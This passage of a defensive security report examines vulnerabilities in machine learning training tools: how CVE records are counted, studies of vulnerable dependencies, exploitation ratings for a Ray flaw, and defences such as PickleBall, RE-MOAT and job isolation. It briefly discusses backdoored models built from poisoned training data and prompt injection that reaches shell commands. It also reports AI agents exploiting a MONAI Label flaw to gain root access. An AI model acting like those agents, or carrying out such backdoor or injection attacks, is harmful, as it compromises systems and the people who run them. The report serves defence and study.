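A downloaded model can include its own Python code as well as weights. If that code has an injection flaw, updating Transformers won't fix it. The model's author has to publish a corrected version, as with any other program. NVIDIA's reasoning about weights doesn't rule out a CVE ID for such a flaw.

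The best reply starts from an exception that NVIDIA itself makes, for models with poisoned training data. An attacker can use such data to give a model a backdoor, so that it behaves normally until a particular word or image appears. The backdoor is in one identifiable set of weights, and updating PyTorch doesn't remove it. Users have to find out whether they have that model and replace it, which is the kind of coordination CVE IDs are designed for.

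The CVE rules let CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) treat a product as a vulnerability if someone has modified it to be malicious, but forbid them to do so for general-purpose malicious code. A respected model that an attacker had secretly altered could therefore qualify for a CVE ID, but a file created as malware could not.

NVIDIA thinks checks on where data and models come from would often handle backdoors better. These checks would help when an attacker swaps one file for another, but they are much less useful when the attacker controls the training process, because the altered model then has valid provenance records. Once someone discovers the backdoor, users still need a way to learn which copies to remove.

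Opinions differ more on where to keep such warnings. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* favours bringing standards for AI vulnerabilities into established systems such as the CVE Program. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose a separate disclosure process because machine learning models have problems that ordinary vulnerability reporting wasn't built to handle. A separate process would suit biased or unreliable answers, which may have no single fix. For a backdoor in a particular file, the CVE list has the advantage that many companies already check it.

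## What the number and pattern of records can prove

Training tools have many CVE records, but this doesn't by itself show that machine learning infrastructure is unusually insecure. That conclusion assumes that each record represents a separate mistake, that the CVE list covers training tools as fully as other software, that researchers search both equally hard, and that attackers use the recorded flaws. All of these assumptions are at least partly wrong, and the errors don't all bias the count in the same direction.

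### One habit, ten records

Under the CVE Program's rules, two problems should have separate IDs if developers can fix one without fixing the other. If the problems depend on each other completely, they must share an ID.

Suppose ten training tools can each run an attacker's code when someone opens a checkpoint. The number of CVE IDs depends on the reason.

| Why the tools are vulnerable | IDs for ten tools |
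|---|---|
| All ten contain the same flawed loading code | 1 |
| Each uses another product's function unsafely, although a safe way to use it exists | 10 |
| All ten use another product's function that nobody can use safely | 1 |
| The CNA doesn't know whether the tools share code, or whether a safe way exists | 10 |

Unsafe uses of pickle normally belong in the second row, because a program can limit which functions the loader may import. They arguably belong in the third, since Python's manual tells users never to unpickle untrusted data. In that case, pickle itself would have a single CVE ID, and NeMo and Transformers4Rec would have none for their checkpoint loaders.

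Ten separate CVE IDs help users, because each tool needs its own update. They are weaker as evidence, because the flaws share a cause in PyTorch, which made pickle its standard format and which the developers of the other tools built on. The ten records show that unsafe loading is a widespread habit, but little about how careful those developers are otherwise.

A single record can matter more than ten others if the flaw it describes affects many programs. CVE-2025-32434 is one record, but its flaw affected every program that relied on PyTorch's weights_only mode in version 2.5.1 or earlier. When the developers of those programs move to a repaired PyTorch, the CVE rules do not allow CNAs to treat the update as a new vulnerability.

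How developers organise their code also affects the count. The web interface kohya_ss has four IDs because four of its functions each passed form fields to a shell. If its developers had written one shared function for running commands, the same flaw would probably have had one ID. When a CNA can't tell whether two problems can be fixed independently, it should assign only one ID, so one ID from a vague report can cover several mistakes.

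### Flaws and attacks that never get a record

CNAs should not assign CVE IDs to flaws in software that was never publicly available. If the insurance company's engineers write their own launcher and make the mistake with the folder called `R&D`, the flaw will never appear on the CVE list. The list therefore shows much more about open-source training tools than about the private code that companies use with them.

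General-purpose malicious code doesn't qualify for a CVE ID either, so the roughly one hundred malicious models on Hugging Face that researchers disclosed in February 2024 would get none under the current rules.

A CNA may, but doesn't have to, assign a CVE ID to a legitimate product that someone has tampered with, such as the release of the machine learning package LiteLLM that sent out users' cloud credentials. If the attackers had published the same code as a new package with a misspelled name, it would have been ineligible for one, even though victims would have lost the same credentials.

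Some tampered products do get CVE records. Fixed Intel's *CISA Adds One Known Exploited Vulnerability to Catalog* describes CVE-2026-33634, a record for malicious code in Aqua Security's security scanner, Trivy. CISA added it to the KEV catalog. Counting supply-chain attacks by CVE ID will include cases like this one and miss others that did just as much harm.

### Where researchers look

Bounties from firms such as huntr draw researchers to machine learning software. The CVELogic database lists records that huntr assigned for MLflow and vLLM. One of them, CVE-2026-3198, covers a flaw that let any logged-in MLflow user list secrets and model definitions, regardless of their permissions. The same mistake in a payroll program could stay unreported for years if nobody pays people to look for it.

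AI has made it much easier to search for vulnerabilities. The CVE Program (2026) held a forum about this on 30 July 2026, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. In the organisers' survey, some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before. Participants had chosen to attend, and the organisers called the survey a beta test, so that figure probably isn't typical.

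A rise in reports doesn't produce an equal rise in records, because people still have to check each report. Ben Edwards of Empirical Security told the forum that he saw signs of recent growth in publication data, but he warned against relying on anecdotes. His colleague Jerry Gamblin pointed out that more organisations have become CNAs, so the list now includes flaws that might once have gone undocumented.

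AI-written reports can also slow the process. Participants complained of duplicates and false alarms. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA described reports with fabricated evidence, and others had seen references to functions that didn't exist. Many teams had backlogs, so a month with few new records for a tool may only mean that its maintainers were overwhelmed.

The CVE Program's pilot for frontier AI companies could again change which products get tested. The program advises participants to test widely used products and those whose suppliers don't respond or have no CNA. Many small training tools are in the second group. If the supplier isn't a CNA, the participant can assign an ID after 72 hours unless another CNA has done so. An AI company that worked through these tools could produce dozens of records in a few weeks, even if the code had not changed for years.

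Those records should be better than many existing ones because participants must provide reproducible evidence, have a person validate it, and specify the weakness type. Participants should also publish records for minor flaws, so the number of records could rise faster than the danger.

Attention from security researchers can't explain every difference in the number of known vulnerabilities between packages. A study of 52 language-model repositories found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation (0.15) between how many of them used a package and how many known vulnerabilities it had. But use in those repositories is a poor measure of how closely security researchers have examined a package.

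### Vulnerable dependencies in 52 repositories

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the public code for 52 large language models (LLMs), identified 482 Python packages the code used, and found 890 vulnerabilities listed for those packages in Snyk's database. The packages include the training tools TensorFlow, PyTorch and Transformers, as well as general software such as the web framework Django.

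TensorFlow, Django, and Ansible (a tool for configuring servers) accounted for 71% of the vulnerabilities. The yearly total peaked at 239 in 2021, and 200 of those were in TensorFlow. A single TensorFlow update fixed 117 low-severity flaws. The 2021 peak therefore mostly reflects what happened to one package, and is weak evidence of a security crisis across AI software.

The median time between a vulnerability's introduction and its disclosure was 56.2 months, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages generally. Flaws in machine learning software therefore seem to stay hidden longer. This may be because these packages get less scrutiny, as the researchers suggest, but their way of measuring the delay could also have made it look longer.

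Each flaw was dated from the release of the earliest affected version, which can make it seem older than it is. Databases often leave the start of the affected range open when nobody has worked out which version introduced the flaw. For example, Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Injection Affecting ray package, versions [,2.52.0)* (2025) covers every version of Ray before 2.52.0. The flaw is in the Jobs API and can't be older than that API, but this method would date it from Ray's first release. TensorFlow also accounts for a large share of the flaws, which could strongly affect the median.

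The study's other prominent figure is that 75.8% of the models had a vulnerable dependency, meaning 25 of the 33 repositories that listed their dependencies in a configuration file. The researchers counted a listed range as vulnerable if it included any vulnerable version. A file that specifies "version 4 or later" could therefore count as vulnerable even if a new installation would download a patched release.

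They also note that a repository may never call the vulnerable function in a package it uses. The figure therefore measures possible exposure, and the share of projects that an attacker could actually break into is probably much lower.

### 295 advisories for LLM-related packages

In *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) searched the GitHub advisories published between January 2025 and January 2026 for terms such as "llm", "llama" and "huggingface". They found 295 advisories about 133 packages.

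Code injection (CWE-94) was the most common weakness type, with 24 occurrences. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) had 22 each, and the narrower category for operating system commands (CWE-78) had 19. The researchers found no new type of coding mistake specific to language models.

They also examined 100 of the advisories for risks in the systems' design and found that 18 involved prompt injection, in which someone manipulates a model through the text it receives. If the model can start other programs, that text may end up in a command. The coding mistake is then ordinary command injection, and the weakness number doesn't show that a language model was involved.

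Training tools are a small part of this sample. The LLM packages given as examples are vLLM, Ollama, LangChain and LiteLLM, which people use to run finished models or build applications with them. Keras, a training tool, belongs to a smaller group of packages that people also use without language models. Another 35 advisories concerned packages whose main purpose was unrelated to language models.

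A keyword search can also miss training tools whose advisories give few details. The five-word description in Microsoft's DeepSpeed advisory contains none of the search terms that the researchers mention. That advisory came out before the study period, but the search would probably have missed an identical one published in 2025.

The two studies differ on which flaws are most common. In the dependency study, the largest category was denial of service, in which an attacker stops a program from working. It had 262 cases, compared with only 29 for arbitrary code execution. In the GitHub sample, injection and deserialization flaws were the most common. Much of the difference probably comes from TensorFlow, whose compiled code is prone to memory errors that crash the program. The GitHub sample has many web-facing tools, which are more likely to put a stranger's text into a command.

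Weakness labels can be wrong. GitHub, for example, classified the LLaMA-Factory command injection as cross-site scripting. AI may make this worse. At the CVE Program's forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research showing that language models are better at recognising vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE number.

Neither study tested whether machine learning software is less secure than other software of similar size and age. Shifat and colleagues had no comparison group, and the dependency study compared its results with published figures from a different sample.

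### Flagged models in downstream code

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, mostly wanted to learn how far vulnerable models spread. They studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face that the security company Protect AI had flagged. This is a count of models rather than software flaws, and the flags are not CVE records. Some of the models could run code when loaded, some could run it while in use, and others had backdoors built into their structure.

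The researchers searched GitHub for the models' names and found 3,757 of them, or 22.1%, in the code of 5,040 repositories. The most frequently mentioned, with 976 occurrences, was a small test model that Hugging Face made. Developers use it mainly in automated tests, so a mention of a flagged model doesn't necessarily mean that a company relies on it.

A closer analysis traced what happened to each model's name in 1,156 selected Python files from 817 repositories, excluding tests. Software found structures that recurred in many files, such as passing the name directly to a loading function. None of the recurring patterns included a check on where the model came from. Some developers had turned on `trust_remote_code` in the same line that loaded a flagged model.

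Training tools appear in this study because people used them to load the models. Transformers was the main library in 332 of the 817 repositories and PyTorch in 54. The findings are therefore evidence of how developers use these tools, which CVE counts can't provide. A project can have the latest version of every package and still load a flagged model in an unsafe way.

But the method may miss some precautions. A check that occurs in only a few projects won't show up as a common pattern, and a company may scan models before its code loads them. The results show that visible checks are rare in this public code, but they don't prove that nobody takes precautions.

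### EPSS, SSVC and the KEV catalog

Counting records gives every flaw equal weight. CVSS rates how severe a flaw could be, but attackers may never exploit a severe flaw. Three other systems are meant to help with this.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses a model to estimate the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, according to 0dayNews' *KEV Tracker*. FIRST, which also maintains CVSS, calculates the score by comparing the flaw with others that attackers did or didn't exploit. The score covers exploitation anywhere, so it doesn't account for whether a particular company uses the product or has exposed it to the internet.

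Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) is a decision tree that uses answers to a few questions about a flaw to determine how urgently to act. Many CVE records include CISA's answers to three of the questions: whether anyone has exploited the flaw or demonstrated an exploit, whether attackers could automate the attack, and whether it gives them total or partial control of the software. Each organisation has to work out for itself how much the attack would damage its work.

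CISA (2026) adds a flaw to the KEV catalog on the basis of "evidence of active exploitation", rather than a forecast or a decision tree. A flaw also needs a CVE ID to be listed, so the catalog omits anything that the CVE rules exclude.

These systems can rank flaws differently from CVSS. Under CVSS 3.1, PyTorch's CVE-2025-32434 scores 9.8, DeepSpeed's CVE-2024-43497 scores 8.4 or 7.8, and the browser attack on Ray, CVE-2025-62593, scores 8.8. PyTorch's flaw has the highest score, but attackers are known to have used the one in Ray.

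In its first SSVC answers for DeepSpeed and Ray, CISA judged that both attacks were hard to automate and would give the attacker total control. The answers differed only because CISA knew of no exploit for DeepSpeed, while Ray's flaw had a public proof of concept. PyTorch's flaw would probably also fit the proof-of-concept answer, since Zhou and Song publicly described an attack in 2025. Running code in the training process would count as total control.

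Known exploitation is strong evidence that a flaw in a training tool is dangerous, but the lack of it is only weak evidence that the flaw is safe, especially if the flaw is in file loading. Security companies watch the internet for traces of attacks on public servers. But if a developer opens a malicious checkpoint on her own machine, the attack may look like any other training job, and her company has little reason to publish what happened even if it finds out.

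### How CVE-2025-62593 moved up the list

The flaw that let a website submit jobs to Ray had a severe score from the start, but the other ratings gave little warning.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 November 2025 | GitHub publishes the record with a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.4 (Critical) |
| 28 November 2025 | CISA adds its SSVC answers: proof of concept, not automatable, total impact |
| 1 December 2025 | A CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8 and a rating of "Important" appear in copies of the record |
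| 15 April 2026 | The NVD modifies its entry, which has the status "Deferred" |
| 17 August 2026 | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalog |

The first two entries come from the CVE Program's *Ray is vulnerable to RCE via Safari & Firefox Browsers* (2025), and the next two come from OpenCVE (2025), which logs changes to vulnerability data. Red Hat said it chose "Important" over "Critical" because the attack requires a user's involvement as well as DNS rebinding. That described the difficulty fairly, but a company that hurried only for critical flaws could have used it as a reason to wait.

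"Deferred" meant that NVD staff did not plan to enrich the record soon. The status changed on the day NIST stopped trying to analyse every record. GitHub had supplied the severity score, weakness types and fixed version, so someone who read the entry in April could still have learned everything needed to upgrade. But a scanner that depended on the NVD's own product data might have missed the flaw.

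The EPSS scores also gave little cause for alarm. Snyk's entry at one point listed a probability of 0.02%, lower than the scores of about 95% of other flaws. The probability had risen to only 0.37% by the time of the KEV listing, according to CraftedSignal's *Active Exploitation of Code Injection Vulnerability in Ray* (2026).

The attacks don't prove that these estimates were wrong. If 5,000 flaws each have a 0.02% chance of exploitation in a given month, attackers will exploit about one of them that month on average, and Ray's could have been that one. But a company that ignores every flaw with a low EPSS score should expect an occasional attack through one of them.

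The SSVC answer was probably accurate in November, when the only known exploit was a researcher's demonstration. OpenCVE's copy, from April or later, still had the same answer. Because CISA didn't publish details of the attacks, it isn't clear whether the answer was out of date by then or the attacks hadn't started yet.

Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-62593* cites VulnCheck's catalogue of exploited flaws but not CISA's, which suggests that VulnCheck listed the flaw first. Copies of the data can be out of date. CraftedSignal's page reports that CISA had added the flaw to its KEV catalog, but the data field on the same page still reads "KEV: no".

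A company that waited for the KEV listing would have left Ray unpatched for 264 days after the fix was available. Installing every update with a critical score would have protected it from this attack, but it would also have had to install many updates for flaws that nobody ever used.

*U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* (Paganini, 2026) reports another listing three days later. The flaw, CVE-2026-64849, let a stranger use an exposed MLflow server to send requests to other systems. CISA also listed the GPUStack flaw on 9 November 2026, so that year it added flaws in at least three tools for running machine learning work. All three tools provide services over a network, where attacks are easier to notice, so the listings don't show that attackers prefer attacking services to using malicious files.

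### Claims the records can support

The records show that developers of different training tools keep making the same few mistakes. NVIDIA's engineers and LLaMA-Factory's developers both hardcoded `trust_remote_code` to "true", and several projects passed checkpoints to an unrestricted loader. The code and the fixes show these mistakes directly, so the pattern doesn't depend on how many IDs the CNAs assigned.

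A well-documented record is also good evidence about one product. It lists the versions that have a particular flaw and a version that fixes it. Users can act on this without knowing whether the product has more flaws than its competitors.

The KEV listings are evidence that attackers use flaws in machine learning infrastructure, but they can't be used to estimate how often. For Ray, an internet scan is better evidence of the state of real installations than any number of CVE records, even if some of the 230,000 servers Oligo Security counted were decoys.

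Researchers could test whether training tools are unusually insecure by comparing them with other programs of similar size, age and purpose. The same reviewers would spend the same time on each program and count flaws in the same way. A higher rate of flaws in the training tools would be evidence that they are less secure. CVE totals can't replace this comparison because nobody controlled how much effort went into finding the flaws.

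The absence of CVE records is therefore not a good reason for the developer at the insurance company to choose a training tool. A small project with no records may never have had a security review, while she can at least use PyTorch's records to see which versions to avoid.

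## Defences for machine learning development environments

People who run training machines can try to keep an attacker's code from running, limit what it can reach if it does run, and find and replace vulnerable tools. Upgrading promptly is not enough. In November 2026 CISA listed a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. According to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026), AI agents had used the flaw to get root access before a fix was available.

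Suppose a university laboratory has no full-time security staff and ten researchers who share four servers with eight GPUs each. The researchers submit jobs through Ray, download models from the Hugging Face Hub and keep their checkpoints in a shared folder.

### Preventing code execution

The laboratory could accept other people's weights only as safetensors files, which contain no instructions to run. But this would rule out many popular models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that in March 2025, about 45% of the Hub repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained pickle files. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle files. A researcher can often convert such a model on an isolated machine and copy only the safetensors file to the cluster, but this takes time and doesn't work for every model.

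A safe file format doesn't protect against malicious Python code that comes with a model. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) concludes that no format can guarantee safe loading, and its survey found that users trust security settings more than they should. The laboratory also needs a rule for using `trust_remote_code`. For example, a second person could review the code, and the job could then load only the reviewed revision.

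For the remaining pickle files, PyTorch's weights_only mode blocks the simplest attacks, but it also rejects some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function or class that the mode doesn't allow by default. Flair's developers turned the mode off for this reason.

Neither measure protects a job server, which needs a login. Ray plans to make its token the default in version 2.59 for clusters on a single machine and in version 2.61 for all clusters, according to its documentation. The laboratory has to prepare, because every server and researcher's computer will need the same token. The tokens never expire, and Ray sends them unencrypted over ordinary HTTP connections. On Kubernetes, Ray 2.55 and later can instead use role-based access control, in which an administrator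 gives rights to individual accounts. A login can also have flaws, as GPUStack's did.

### PickleBall

PyTorch's weights_only mode uses the same short allow-list for every model, so it rejects models from libraries that define their own classes. PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, makes a separate list for each type of model by analysing the library's source code. A legitimate file should need only the functions and classes that rebuild the model's parts, and the library's code shows most of them.

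The user first tells PickleBall which class the file should contain. PickleBall then works through a queue that starts with this class:

1. If a class has a `__reduce__` method, PickleBall finds the function that the method returns. It allows files to import and call that function, and adds the types of the function's arguments to the queue.
2. If a class has no such method, PickleBall allows files to import the class but not to call it as a function. It adds the class's subclasses and the types of its attributes (the values its objects hold) to the queue.
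3. PickleBall repeats this until the queue is empty. Each class can enter the queue only once, so the process always ends.

For example, a model class might hold a tensor whose `__reduce__` method returns a function that reads weights from a file. The policy would allow the model class and that function but block any function that runs operating system commands, because no part of the model needs one.

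Allowed imports and allowed calls are on separate lists because calling is more dangerous than importing. The policies for the 16 libraries in the study allowed between 767 and 1,816 imports, but let a file call only 61 to 64 functions.

When someone loads a model, PickleBall replaces Python's pickle loader and enforces the policy. If a file tries to import something the policy doesn't allow, PickleBall substitutes a harmless placeholder and stops with an error only if the program tries to use it. A model can therefore still load if the forbidden item is something the program doesn't use, such as an old training record.

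The researchers tested PickleBall on 252 benign models and 84 malicious ones. They collected 82 of the malicious models from earlier studies of the Hub and built the other two to get past scanners. A benign model counted as a success only if it loaded and gave the same output as it did with the ordinary loader.

| Tool | Benign models accepted, of 252 | Malicious models missed, of 84 |
|---|---|---|
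| PickleBall | 201 (79.8%) | 0 |
| PyTorch's weights_only mode | 157 (62.3%) | 0 |
| ModelScan, which looks for forbidden functions in the file | 236 (93.7%) | 9 |
| ModelTracer, which looks for suspicious actions during loading | 252 (100%) | 40 |

PickleBall's advantage over weights_only comes from four libraries: Flair, the speech library PyAnnote, and two generations of the object detector YOLO. The weights_only mode accepted none of their 95 models, while PickleBall accepted 46. PickleBall did worse on a speech synthesis library, where two models loaded but opened another pickle file during use. The weights_only test covered only loading, so it couldn't have detected this problem.

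The overall figure of 79.8% depends heavily on which models the researchers included. They took 76 from a single library, and both restricted loaders accepted all of them. A laboratory that works mainly with YOLO would see a much lower acceptance rate, since PickleBall accepted only 15 of the 51 newer-generation YOLO models. YOLO accounted for 44 of the 51 failures overall, and the cause was inconsistent naming. A file might refer to `models.common.Conv` when the library's full name for that class is `yolov5.models.common.Conv`. Better software could probably fix this.

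PickleBall is fast. It took a median of 14 seconds to make a policy, and each version of a library needs only one. It added a median of 1.75% to loading time. But the researchers had to adjust the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

PickleBall's perfect score against malicious models is less impressive because apparently none of them was designed to defeat it. An attacker might be able to do harm by combining permitted functions in an unexpected way, although Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack. PickleBall also doesn't prevent memory errors such as CVE-2026-24747, check custom Python code or detect poisoned weights.

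### Limiting what a job can reach

*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on exposed AI workloads that involved both credential theft and cryptocurrency mining. A laboratory can reduce the damage from such a break-in by giving each job less access.

Defences can start with loading unfamiliar models in an isolated virtual machine or container that has no network connection, no credentials and no access to shared folders. If a model runs malicious code, there is little for it to steal. A virtual machine gives stronger protection than a container, because containers share the host's operating system kernel and a flaw in the kernel could let the code escape.

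Training jobs need more access, at least to their data and checkpoints. The laboratory can give each job a credential that works for an hour and opens only that job's folder. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used CVE-2026-64849, the request-forwarding flaw in MLflow, to steal credentials and other secrets. A stolen credential that expires within the hour is much less useful to an attacker than a permanent key, but malicious code inside a running job can keep using the job's credential and can probably obtain a new one whenever the job does. A three-week job also needs a reliable way to renew its credential, or it will fail when it next tries to save a checkpoint.

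The cluster should have its own network, because both PyTorch and Ray rely on one for protection. Ray's developers also recommend separate clusters for groups whose work has to stay apart. This would leave some of the laboratory's GPUs idle, since one group couldn't easily borrow another's. Some platforms include part of the protection, such as Red Hat's OpenShift AI, which provides a controlled network for Ray clusters in version 3.0. Researchers will need a secure tunnel to open the dashboard from home.

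A firewall can also limit outgoing traffic to a few approved destinations, such as the laboratory's storage and a local copy of the packages it uses. This would have blocked the test connection that attackers in the second ShadowRay campaign used to find vulnerable servers. But those attackers later sent instructions through GitLab and GitHub, which many laboratories would approve because their researchers use them every day. Strict limits also break jobs that install a package or report to an online experiment tracker, so someone has to maintain the list of approved destinations.

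### Watching what a model does

Most scanners examine the model file. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, RE-MOAT, that instead runs the model and monitors what it does to the computer. A program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. RE-MOAT compares these requests with a list of the actions expected from a particular framework at a particular stage, such as loading or making predictions. For instance, loading a model from a local file should not require contacting a remote server.

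The researchers made the lists by running 600 benign models they had generated and about 1,000 from the Hub, and checked each new type of action by hand. Models built with the same framework behave so similarly that each list needed only 4 to 21 entries. The researchers finished the lists before testing any malicious models.

They then replayed attacks based on eight CVE records, seven for Keras and one for PyTorch, using vulnerable versions or turning off the safeguards. The attacks tried to plant code, steal a file, reveal the victim's internet address or give the attacker a way to log in. Three of the flaws allowed only part of such an attack. RE-MOAT detected all 23 attacks. It also detected four that used a TensorFlow technique and four that used a weakness in Keras's TFSMLayer that wasn't public at the time. None of its rules referred to any of these flaws, so the results are good evidence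 that it can detect attacks that use new flaws with similar effects.

In a larger test, RE-MOAT checked 77,974 model files from the Hub as they loaded. It flagged 23, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. They didn't inspect the other files by hand, so the number of malicious models RE-MOAT missed is unknown. They also left out 10,815 files that needed packages they hadn't installed.

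The researchers also tested RE-MOAT on PickleBall's collection of models. It made no mistakes under their own definition of a malicious model, but missed 21 of 80 under PickleBall's. Eighteen of those 21 only used Python's `eval` function to print a message or do something similar. A laboratory would probably still want to know that a model it had downloaded was running unexpected code, even if the file could reasonably be called harmless.

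RE-MOAT added between 0.1 and 2.3 seconds of preparation and up to about 3.2 seconds of tracing on a laptop. This is acceptable for checking a model once, before anyone uses it, but the researchers say continuous monitoring would need faster tracing. RE-MOAT records violations but doesn't stop them, so the check should run on an isolated machine. Malicious code that detects the tracing could delay its attack until after the check.

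The tests covered loading and prediction but not training. A training job writes checkpoints and communicates with other machines, so its list of expected actions would probably be longer, and an attack would be easier to hide among them.

### Finding vulnerable tools

A vulnerability scanner usually inventories the software on a machine and looks up each name and version in a database. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) explains why Ray may be missing from the inventory. Researchers usually install it as a Python package, while many inventories cover only standard business applications. Ray is also common in containers and on cloud GPU servers that the organisation's management software doesn't cover. Field Effect suggests searching package lists and container images, and checking the network for ports 8265 and 10001, which Ray commonly uses.

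Tools that specialise in listing packages also miss many of them. In *Beyond Compliance*, Bhuiyan, Besbes and colleagues (2026) tested four tools that produce a software bill of materials (SBOM), a list of a program's components. They installed everything that each of 200 Python projects required and compared the installed packages with the tools' lists. On average, the tools found between 32% and 66% of the packages. The best tool gave the correct version for about 70% of the packages it correctly identified, while GitHub's tool did so for 22%.

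This is partly because developers don't always specify package versions. When GitHub's tool gave no version for a package, the most common reason was that the project's file didn't specify one. Without a version, a database returns every vulnerability recorded for the package. A search for setuptools without a version returned six vulnerabilities, only two of which affected the version in question.

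The laboratory can avoid much of this by listing the packages actually installed in each Python environment and container, rather than relying on project files. Python's package installer, pip, can produce this list, with exact versions and the names that databases of Python flaws use. When a new flaw in Ray becomes public, one search shows who has a vulnerable version, including a student who installed it for a course and forgot about it. The laboratory has to keep the list up to date, and the list won't include code that someone copied into a project.

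Containers create further gaps. Bufalino, Blaise and Secci (2025), in *ORCA*, found that none of the six existing scanners they tested could detect software that an image's author had downloaded directly from the internet. This practice occurred in 187 of 600 popular images, although half of those came from a single publisher. Some developers also delete the records of the operating system's package manager to save space. In a test image, this reduced the number of vulnerabilities that one scanner found from 1,164 to 6. A scan that reports few vulnerabilities may therefore mean that the scanner couldn't detect the software.

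Bufalino and Blaise (2025), in *SBOMproof*, found that many inventory and scanning tools are incompatible, so combining them can leave a large number of vulnerabilities in operating system packages undetected. The laboratory could test its own set-up by scanning an image that contains an old version of Ray.

A scanner can also detect the tool but give no warning because its database hides the flaw. *Google's OSV Fix Just Added 500+ New Advisories* (Leitschuh, 2025) describes how OSV treated disputed records as withdrawn, which hid CVE-2023-48022, Ray's missing login, while attackers were using it. GitHub's data had the same problem. OSV corrected its rule in 2025, which restored more than 500 advisories, and OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) now marks the Ray flaw as disputed. The flaw was also missing from CISA's KEV catalog as of October 2025. Leitschuh explains that CISA lists a flaw only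 when there is a clear action to take, and Anyscale had issued no patch.

Scanners can also keep warning about something an upgrade can't fix. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user upgraded PyTorch from 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because of an alert about distributed training, but the alert remained. A reply suggested the alert came from CVE-2024-5480, which had been rejected, probably because of PyTorch's warning about untrusted networks. The user would have to secure the network instead, and could then record why the alert no longer needed attention.

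### Upgrading a cluster in use

If the laboratory's inventory shows a version of Ray older than 2.52.0 on the cluster, on two laptops and in a container image that a former student built, all of them are vulnerable to the browser attack, CVE-2025-62593. Field Effect cites a report that the operators of the RondoDox botnet added this attack to their tools within days of its disclosure. If the report is correct, waiting for the KEV listing would have been dangerous.

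The laptops are easy to upgrade. The container image takes more work because someone has to rebuild it with the new version, restart everything that uses it and delete the old copy. If the old copy remains, another student may start the vulnerable version again.

The cluster is harder to upgrade because it is nine days into a three-week training job. Replacing Ray's files on disk doesn't change the code the running job has already loaded into memory. Ray's machines also normally need matching versions, so the laboratory can't upgrade them one at a time during the job. It has to stop the job, upgrade all four servers and restart from the latest checkpoint. If the job saves a checkpoint every hour, the restart will lose at most one hour of work on each of the 32 GPUs, or about 0.2% of the job's 16,128 GPU-hours.

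The bigger worry is that the job may not work after the upgrade. Researchers often pin their software to exact versions so that they can repeat an experiment later. A new version of one package may require new versions of others, and these can change the results or fail to load an old checkpoint. One of the PyAnnote models in the PickleBall study needed a class that the current library keeps only for compatibility with old files. The laboratory should copy a checkpoint and try a short run with the new software before it stops the main job.

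If the test fails, the laboratory can finish the job with the old version behind a stricter firewall and block researchers' laptops from connecting to Ray directly, so that a malicious web page opened on a laptop can't reach the cluster. Afterwards, it can keep the old environment to reproduce its results, but only on an isolated machine.

### Six flaws and five controls

The table shows how five controls would have affected attacks on flaws from earlier sections. "Stopped" means the control would have prevented the attack from running code. "Limited" means it would have reduced the number of possible attackers or the damage they could do. The restricted loader is PyTorch's weights_only mode as it worked when the flaw existed. A contained job runs in isolation with short-lived credentials and restricted outgoing traffic.

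| Flaw | Safetensors files only | Restricted loader | Login on services | Separate network | Contained job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-23298: Transformers4Rec loads a malicious checkpoint | Stopped | Stopped | Not affected | Not affected | Limited |
| CVE-2025-32434: a file gets around weights_only mode | Stopped | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Limited |
| CVE-2025-33236: NeMo runs Python code supplied with a model | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Not affected | Limited |
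| CVE-2024-52803: LLaMA-Factory passes a folder name to the shell | Not affected | Not affected | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| CVE-2023-48022: Ray accepts jobs from anyone who can connect | Not affected | Not affected | Stopped | Limited | Limited |
| CVE-2025-62593: a web page submits a job to Ray | Not affected | Not affected | Stopped | Limited | Limited |

The entries are for a laboratory that applies each control everywhere. A login stops the browser attack only if it protects Ray's own port. On versions with this flaw, this required a proxy that the browser couldn't bypass.

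Containment is the only control that helps with all six flaws, but it doesn't prevent attackers from exploiting any of them. It is also the most inconvenient control for researchers, who may find that a package won't install or that a job can't reach a dataset. Requiring a login on Ray inconveniences them much less once the token is set up. The laboratory should probably start with that login and a closed network for the cluster, since ShadowRay's attackers needed only an open port.

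Controls that are too strict can lead researchers to work around them. If approval for a new model takes a week, a researcher with a deadline may load it on a laptop that holds passwords and private data. An isolated machine that anyone in the laboratory can use without approval would be a safer place to try it.
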